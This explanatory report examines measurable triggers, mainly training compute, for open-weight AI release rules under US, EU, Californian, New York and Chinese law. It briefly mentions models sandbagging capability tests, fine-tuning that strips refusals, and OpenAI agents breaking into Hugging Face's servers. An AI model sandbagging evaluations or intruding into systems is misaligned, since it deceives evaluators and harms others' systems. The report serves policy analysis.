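# Measurable Criteria for Deciding Which AI Models May Be Released with Open Weights

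## What is being decided, and what can be measured about a model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A modern language model has billions of them. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and lets people use the models only through a service it oversees. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind publish the weights of some of theirs. People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch.

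Some laws and proposals use a number to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights or must test the model first. Such a rule needs a proxy, which is a measurable property that stands in for the risk, and a trigger, which is the value of that property at which the rule begins to apply.

### A step that nobody can take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish open models. OpenAI could post a corrected version of that model, but the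 copies people had already downloaded would still work as before. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision.

Publication also gives users control over the safeguards. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a person who has downloaded the weights can choose not to run the filter. Others sit inside it, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, can remove those refusals, and so can direct edits to the weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models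 are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the usual label for a model stripped of its refusals, though this is a count of search results and may include many variants of the same few models. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and retrain, and they expect deliberate misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

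Developers can see less of how a model is used once its weights are open. When people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic could find and ban the accounts because the requests passed through its systems. An open-weight model runs on the user's hardware, so the developer has no record of the requests. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA say that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". They caution against judging risk by this alone, because it also depends on the model, its use and the protections around it.

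Withholding a model's weights still has drawbacks. CBS News reported that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. Researchers who study a model's internals also need the weights, as do hospitals or ministries that cannot send their data to someone else's computers.

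### Four things to count or test

Ideally a rule would limit the risk directly, as rules in other industries do. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this example to show what an AI equivalent might look like: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such a figure reliably for a general-purpose model. For an open release, the relevant quantity is the narrower marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by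 the US telecommunications agency NTIA, calls marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify. Rule-makers therefore use proxies.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on a computer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand of them running for a year would reach roughly 10^25, the order of magnitude at which the EU's threshold sits. (Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so a real run would take longer.)

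There is less agreement on what to include in the total than on how to calculate it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one large run that produces the basic model, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of. Those shares date from 2024 and may be too low for models that go through long reinforcement learning after pre-training. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice matters because, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, work after pre-training can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would.

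Parameter count is the number of trained values in a model. Developers often put it in the model's name. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has about seven billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has two counts because each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a small part of its parameters. The total count covers all the parameters, and the active count covers only those the model uses for each token. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

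A general benchmark is a standard test of broad ability such as reasoning, mathematics or coding. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

A dangerous-capability test evaluates whether a model can give material help with a specific serious harm. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge for biological work, which laboratory workers learn from practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Such scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. For open-weight models, elicitation has to include fine-tuning, because people who download the model can fine-tune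 it too.

### Selecting and forbidding

A rule can use a numerical threshold in two ways. It can select models for scrutiny, requiring developers of models above the threshold to notify a regulator, run tests or submit to a review. Or it can ban developers from publishing the weights of any model above the threshold, regardless of the model's other properties.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) draws this distinction for proposed international agreements on training. Above a "regulated" threshold, an activity needs a licence or monitoring, and above a "strict" one, it is prohibited. One proposal it compares starts oversight at 10^22 FLOP and prohibits training above 10^24, while another uses 10^25 and 10^27. The same proxy can therefore trigger both oversight and prohibition, at different thresholds. Choosing the proxy leaves those thresholds largely undecided, since the strict limits on training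 compute in the four proposals that have one differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only to select models for closer examination, and would base decisions about whether a risky activity goes ahead mainly on capability tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute threshold for a pause, on the ground that tests of dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of.

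A rule that on paper only selects models for further duties can in practice forbid their open release, if no open-weight developer can meet those duties. Tse and colleagues observe that many existing safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. If a regulator imposed those duties on every model above some threshold, it would ban open release above that threshold without an explicit prohibition. One therefore has to read the duties attached to a threshold to tell whether it only selects models or also bans their open release.

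### Five qualities of a proxy

Heim and Koessler grade eleven possible measures on seven features, in what they call a first-pass ranking. Five of the features bear on whether a measure can serve as a trigger for release: how closely it follows the risk, how early it can be known, what it costs to measure, whether outsiders can verify it, and how well it resists manipulation. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds as a first filter, based the grades on their own judgment rather than on data.

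A measurement is closer to risk when fewer steps separate it from the harm. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to accompany more capability, and more capability tends to accompany more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and training compute depends on all three as a measure of risk. A dangerous-capability test is much closer to risk because it tests capability directly, but it still does not measure risk itself. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues, two equally capable models can warrant different release policies if attackers have substitutes for only one of them, or if defenders can make better use of one than the other.

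A developer can estimate compute and set the parameter count before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only after training at least part of it. This difference matters more for rules about training than for rules about release, since a finished model always exists before anyone publishes it. It still matters somewhat for release, because a company would rather know before paying for training that it won't be allowed to publish the model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in rented chips.

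Measures that are more closely tied to the harm a model could do take more effort. Counting parameters takes almost none, and a developer can work out training compute from the model's design or from hardware records. Benchmarks take some computing time. A serious dangerous-capability test needs specialists in the relevant field and a good deal of work to draw out what the model can do.

Outside verification is harder to grade because it differs before and after release. After release, anyone can count the parameters and rerun the benchmarks. But the decision is made before release, when the weights are still on the developer's machines and an evaluator needs permission to access them. In principle, compute is easier to verify at that stage, because the company that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance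 of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

A developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, so the obvious way to stay under a compute threshold also reduces the risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines some less obvious ways. Parameter count is easier to game, because pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little, can lower it without much loss of ability. Tests are easier still, since a company can pick favourable ones or build a model to do badly on them. A model may also underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging.

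The table uses Heim and Koessler's grades for compute and parameter count. They put all capability evaluations in a single row, so the table's separate entries for benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests are based on the differences described above.

| Proxy | Closeness to risk | When it is known | Cost to measure | Verification by outsiders | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
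| Training compute | Medium | Estimate before training | Low | High in principle; mostly self-reported so far | High |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | Before training | Low | High | Medium |
| General benchmark | Medium | During or after training | Low to medium | Medium; needs access to the model | Low to medium |
| Dangerous-capability test | Medium to high | During or after training | High | Low to medium; needs access and specialists | Low to medium |

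### Two ways of being wrong

Because every proxy is imprecise, every trigger misclassifies some models. Some cross the threshold although releasing them would do no serious harm (false positives), and others stay below it although releasing them would do serious harm (false negatives).

The harm from a trigger's false positives depends on whether it selects models for testing or forbids their release. Suppose, for illustration, that developers want to publish 200 models in a year, that four of these would give real help with a biological or cyber attack, and that a trigger catches 20 models, including three of the four. The trigger then has 17 false positives and one false negative. If it selects models for testing, the developers of the 17 harmless models lose some time and money. If it forbids release, the public loses 17 useful models. In both cases, the dangerous model that the trigger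 missed is released. Lowering the trigger might catch that model, but would also produce more false positives.

Each proxy can miss capable models for a different reason. The official definition NTIA used in its report covered only models with at least ten billion parameters, and NTIA conceded that this excluded many highly capable open models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a model trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on benchmarks of general ability. Dangerous-capability tests produce false negatives because it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. When testers fail to elicit an ability, they may only have given up too soon.

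People disagree about whether it is worse to restrict a safe model or to release a dangerous one. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could also be a serious mistake. Tse and colleagues want evaluation triggers set lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot fix the mistake after release if an evaluation misses a danger.

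That last argument is strong for a model that can do something new, but weaker when similar weights are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b on the biological test that OpenAI gave it. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have kept little from anyone who could download one of the others. None of the four proxies would show this unless someone also measured the models already released.

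## Which rules have set numerical lines, and how do they treat open weights?

Most governments that set a numerical threshold for advanced AI models base it on training compute, usually 10^26 FLOP. The rules differ much more in what a developer must do once a model crosses that threshold. Some require reports or published safety plans, while others require a licence to export the weights. One California bill, which never became law, would have banned the release of a model that posed too great a risk. Rules that mention open weights usually exempt them from some requirement.

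### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model". The companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

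To meet the order's definition, a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Size alone was not enough, even at 200 billion parameters. A model of the required size also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at those tasks, and a model that met the definition was still covered if it had safeguards against misuse. Both provisions suit open weights, because users can modify the model and remove its safeguards.

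A company could hardly tell in advance whether a model would meet that definition, so the order added interim thresholds that companies could calculate. They had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote replacements.

The order did not stop developers from publishing weights. It directed NTIA to study the question, and in July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule to make the reports regular. California, New York and the Commerce Department's export-control office all reused the order's 10^26 figure.

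### The European Union's presumption at 10^25

The EU AI Act sets its line ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model above the line has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the model will cross it, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

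The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP into the category, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
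- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex names three of the four proxies, and its evaluation criterion is broad enough to cover dangerous-capability tests. It does not set a weight for each. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, as methods and hardware improve.

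Developers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk category can be exempt from some requirements. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and to inform the companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both requirements if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or limits it to research or non-commercial use, even if anyone can download the weights.

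The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. A company that put such a model on the EU market would have to meet the full set of duties, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

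The Act does not ban the release of any model because of the compute used to train it. But it requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and publishing the weights removes some of the usual ways of doing so. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to use Article 93 to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power could stop a planned open release, but it would achieve little after the weights are published.

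A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, makes one allowance for marginal risk. A developer need not protect a model's weights under the code's security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. To qualify, the developer has to compare its model's capabilities with those of existing open-weight models, and it cannot do this with a FLOP count.

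### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied only to models that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. If a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the bill would have covered only models trained with more than roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded larger and larger models.

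SB 1047 would have required the developer of a model above the line to write a safety protocol, test the model before release and be able to shut it down. It would also have prohibited the developer from making the model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The decision to release a model above the line would therefore have depended on a judgment about risk.

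This would have been a greater burden for open-weight developers, because the bill also covered "derivatives", including copies and versions that other people had fine-tuned. A developer about to publish weights would have had to consider what the model could do after other people had removed its refusals. The legislature limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

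A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It does not ban release. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

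SB 53 does not exempt open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. A developer's duties depend more on its revenue than on whether it releases weights openly. A company with $400 million in revenue that released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have only the lighter duties. Revenue helps show whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what others could do with the model.

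New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a combined threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million, had a separate clause for some distilled models, and forbade large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced most of the text with duties like California's, adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold, and removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, has no exemption for open weights.

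### An export control that ended where publication began

The US Commerce Department also tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025 its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the department's control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights out of the United States, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries.

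The entry applied only to closed-weight models. *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the rule by the Chinese government-affiliated think tank 赛迪智库, describes the rule as covering certain advanced closed-weight dual-use models. American export regulations generally exclude published technology, and BIS applied the same principle to weights. BIS also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that a licence protects little if an adversary can download something better.

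A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations to a single customer in India, but could have published the same weights worldwide without one. This looks odd as a way to prevent misuse but makes more sense as a way to protect American secrets, because a company that publishes its weights has given up the secret. BIS also judged at the time that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks.

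Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, called this a rescission, and ChinaTalk also dates the end of the rule to May 2025. However, the rule legally remained in place for another year and a half, because BIS had announced only non-enforcement, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explain. BIS formally rescinded it through an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the removal of 4E091 among the interim rule's changes.

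The replacement rule sets a numerical threshold for hardware. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a stated amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. This may affect which models a Chinese company can train, but the rule places no condition on who may publish a finished model.

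### China's draft of October 2026

China proposed its own control on weights a month before the American one formally ended. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists 23 of the 40 under AI. The Beijing law firm JT&N counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

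The core technology of large models is on the restricted list if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "global leading" level, which the draft equates with a place in the global top ten.

The draft does not name the ranking to use. According to ChinaTalk, the draft accepts public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, on measures including overall performance, safety, training efficiency and the number of calls a model receives worldwide. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ranking applies at the time of export. A model can therefore leave the category when better models appear, even though its compute and parameter count stay the same.

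ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released as of 20 October 2026 had an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that China shares with the American rules. If those estimates are right, China's rules would for now cover released Chinese models only through the parameter line or the ranking. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models that cross the parameter line.

"Core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training or speeding up a model's responses. A company that has published a model's weights has usually kept much of the rest private, and it could still need a licence to sell its training code to a foreign partner.

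The announcement excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. For future open-source releases, the ministry offers automatic licensing. Its spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would basically be able to export it as soon as they reported it, in answers reprinted by the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026).

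Suppose a Chinese laboratory has finished a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which puts it over the two-trillion line. The weights are restricted technology while they are only on the laboratory's own servers, and putting them online for foreign users would presumably count as an export. If the system works as the spokesperson described, the laboratory would apply for a licence, receive it automatically and publish the weights, which would fall outside the catalogue once public. The laboratory would therefore have to notify the state before publication, but officials would have little chance to refuse.

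The ministry has yet to settle details that will determine whether the "automatic" licence works that way. If an official could delay or question the licence, it would be closer to a review. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details, and JT&N warns companies not to treat the draft's conveniences as exemptions already in force.

The automatic licence also applies only to restricted technologies, as Akin explains, so it would not help a model in a prohibited category. One such category covers large models trained on China's "core data", the class of data that Chinese law ties most closely to national security, and offered as services. Another covers AI that generates malicious code and disguises it from detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. A developer would have no permitted way to export such a model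 while it remained private. Once the technology is public, however, the exclusion applies even to the prohibited entries, so the state has little left to control if somebody publishes first.

Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, are restricted, with separate exceptions. According to JT&N, one exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the important data in its output. Another applies if the important data is lawfully public. A model that qualifies for either exception is still subject to the three conditions on compute, parameters and ranking.

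### What the Chinese lines are meant to protect

The draft treats offering a model as a service differently from transferring it. According to the ministry's answers, a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API (a connection by which other software sends it requests), an app or a website without an export licence. Installing the same model on infrastructure abroad would be an export, though an automatic licence might cover a company's own overseas cloud. If the main worry were that foreigners might use a powerful model to do harm, the draft would probably restrict the service too.

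ChinaTalk groups the entry on frontier models with those that mainly protect intellectual property, and the entries on malicious code with those that protect state security. I think the frontier-model entry uses compute, parameters and a top-ten place as proxies for a technological lead at least as much as for danger.

The spokesperson also cited the risk that hostile groups could obtain dangerous technology, so the draft serves both aims. Because the licence is automatic for open release, though, the draft gives more weight to spreading Chinese models than to restricting them.

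That choice is less strict than some observers expected. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described officials as settling on three tiers. Developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. The draft's prohibited entries resemble the top tier, but frontier models on the restricted list would get an automatic licence for open release instead of the review Cheung and Wang expected.

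### What already applies in China

One part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the listed technologies. Exports already under way must also be registered. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes of control to a foreign owner and any other case the ministry specifies. The company must state who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what expected price.

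JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what a company must register. The announcement is less clear about whether a company must register a public release, which has no single recipient and no price. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, and thinks this may refer to open-source releases. On 20 November, Akin still considered it unsettled which activities need registration. A cautious developer would probably register a new model above one of the numerical lines before publishing it. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not require developers to wait for approval before publishing.

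The comment period closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue followed in the next weeks. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said the ministries were still expected to determine the final scope. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the amendment as proposed. As of early December, then, the registration duty was in force, and the three conditions had legal effect only through that duty.

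### Naming models instead of setting a number

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a licence letter that named two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using a published metric. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported on 22 June that the department had barred foreign parties from using two AI models. By 6 July, the agency had reported that the department had withdrawn its export-control order on Anthropic's core models.

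A government that restricts models by name can act quickly, and a developer cannot avoid the restriction by training with slightly less compute. But naming a model doesn't show other developers where the limit is, and each new model needs a new decision. The department could restrict Anthropic's models after launch because Anthropic still controlled access to them. To restrict an open-weight model as effectively, it would have to know about the model and name it before the developer published the weights.

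### Restrictions and duties compared

The table separates rules that could restrict a release from those that only add duties. "Restricts" covers any rule under which a developer could be refused permission to publish weights, even if crossing the numerical line is not enough by itself for a refusal.

| Rule | Trigger | What follows | Open weights | Effect on open release | Status in early December 2026 |
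|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | No exemption; separate study | Adds duties | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption at 10^25 FLOP; designation under Annex XIII | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Exemption from some documentation ends at systemic risk | Adds duties; the Commission can restrict a particular model | In force |
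| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, testing, shutdown ability | Covered, including derivatives | Would have restricted release if risk was unreasonable | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework | No exemption | Adds duties | In force since January 2026 |
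| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to SB 53; incident reports within 72 hours | No exemption | Adds duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US ECCN 4E091 | 10^26 operations | Export licence | Published weights exempt | None | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| US letter of June 2026 | None published; two models named | Limits on foreign use | Both models closed | None | Withdrawn by early July 2026 |
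| China, Announcement 48 | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Export licence; registration in the meantime | Public technology excluded; automatic licence for open release | Adds a filing duty if licences are truly automatic; prohibited entries restrict | Draft; registration in force since October 2026 |

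## How well does training compute predict what a released model can do?

A short formula gives a good estimate of the compute used to train most language models:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

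Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and about 38% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws and the Chinese draft. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate counts only the parameters used for each token.

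A developer can also calculate how much compute its hardware allows and design a model to fit. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a large Korean model, with 512 NVIDIA B200 chips available for about 70 days. At each chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, the limit is roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic would about double that limit, and real runs often reach less than half the rated speed. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and days could therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of several.

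### Open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 models, as of mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers have published the weights of four of them:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25;
- xAI's Grok-2, at 3.0 × 10^25;
- Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25;
- NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25.

The number is probably higher now, since Epoch already put several Chinese runs above 10^25 and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) describes one candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, as the largest open-weight model to date, at 2.8 trillion parameters. That figure is the total, but the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. If about 65 billion are active, K3 would have crossed the EU threshold after 26 trillion training tokens, about two-thirds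 more than Llama was trained on.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, but they can get only the parameter count from the published weights. If the developer discloses neither the token count nor enough about its hardware, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows.

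Epoch tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The method put two models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP that were actually below it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which took 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it cannot rule out that they are above it.

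Heim and Koessler think the details of how training compute is measured are not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for following a trend, since a twofold error amounts to six months of growth. But the same error may change the legal duties of a company whose model is near the threshold.

### What scaling laws predict

Researchers expect compute to say something about ability because of scaling laws, which are regularities they have found by training many models of different sizes. As compute rises, a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls along a smooth curve. A simple version is

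L = E + kC^(−a)

where L is the loss, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and k and a are constants fitted to the data. If a is 0.05, for illustration, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the error above E. The curve assumes that the developer increases parameters and data together in a suitable ratio. A developer who spends the compute on a huge model and too little text gets a worse result.

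Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any particular danger. Suppose that one token in 10,000 comes from virology. If a model halved its loss on those tokens and improved nowhere else, its average loss would fall by about 0.005%, too little to notice on the loss curve. A developer could also replace the virology papers in the training data with unrelated text and use exactly as much compute.

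Abilities can also appear less smoothly than loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that supports such thresholds, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since a model whose answers get steadily closer to the right number still scores zero until one is exactly right. This explanation is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because code that nearly works may be useless to an attacker.

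Some abilities are easier to predict from training compute than others. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites research in which code generation improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improved erratically. Hooker adds that many scaling laws are based on fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires training a model.

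### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler accept that the link from compute to risk is crude, but defend compute because it has practical advantages that better measures of risk lack. It is a single quantity that is known early and that cloud companies can check. Unlike a benchmark, which may be out of date in a year, a FLOP will still mean the same thing in ten years. Developers also have their own reasons to estimate it before training, as the A.X K2 team did.

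They also argue that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a separate exemption, because they can't afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, a tenth of their figure for 10^26. They also cite research finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. At that rate, renting chips for the smaller run would cost roughly $3.5 million by late 2026, and staff and earlier experiments would add to that. A start-up can raise $3.5 million, so the argument is now much stronger for the American threshold than for the European one.

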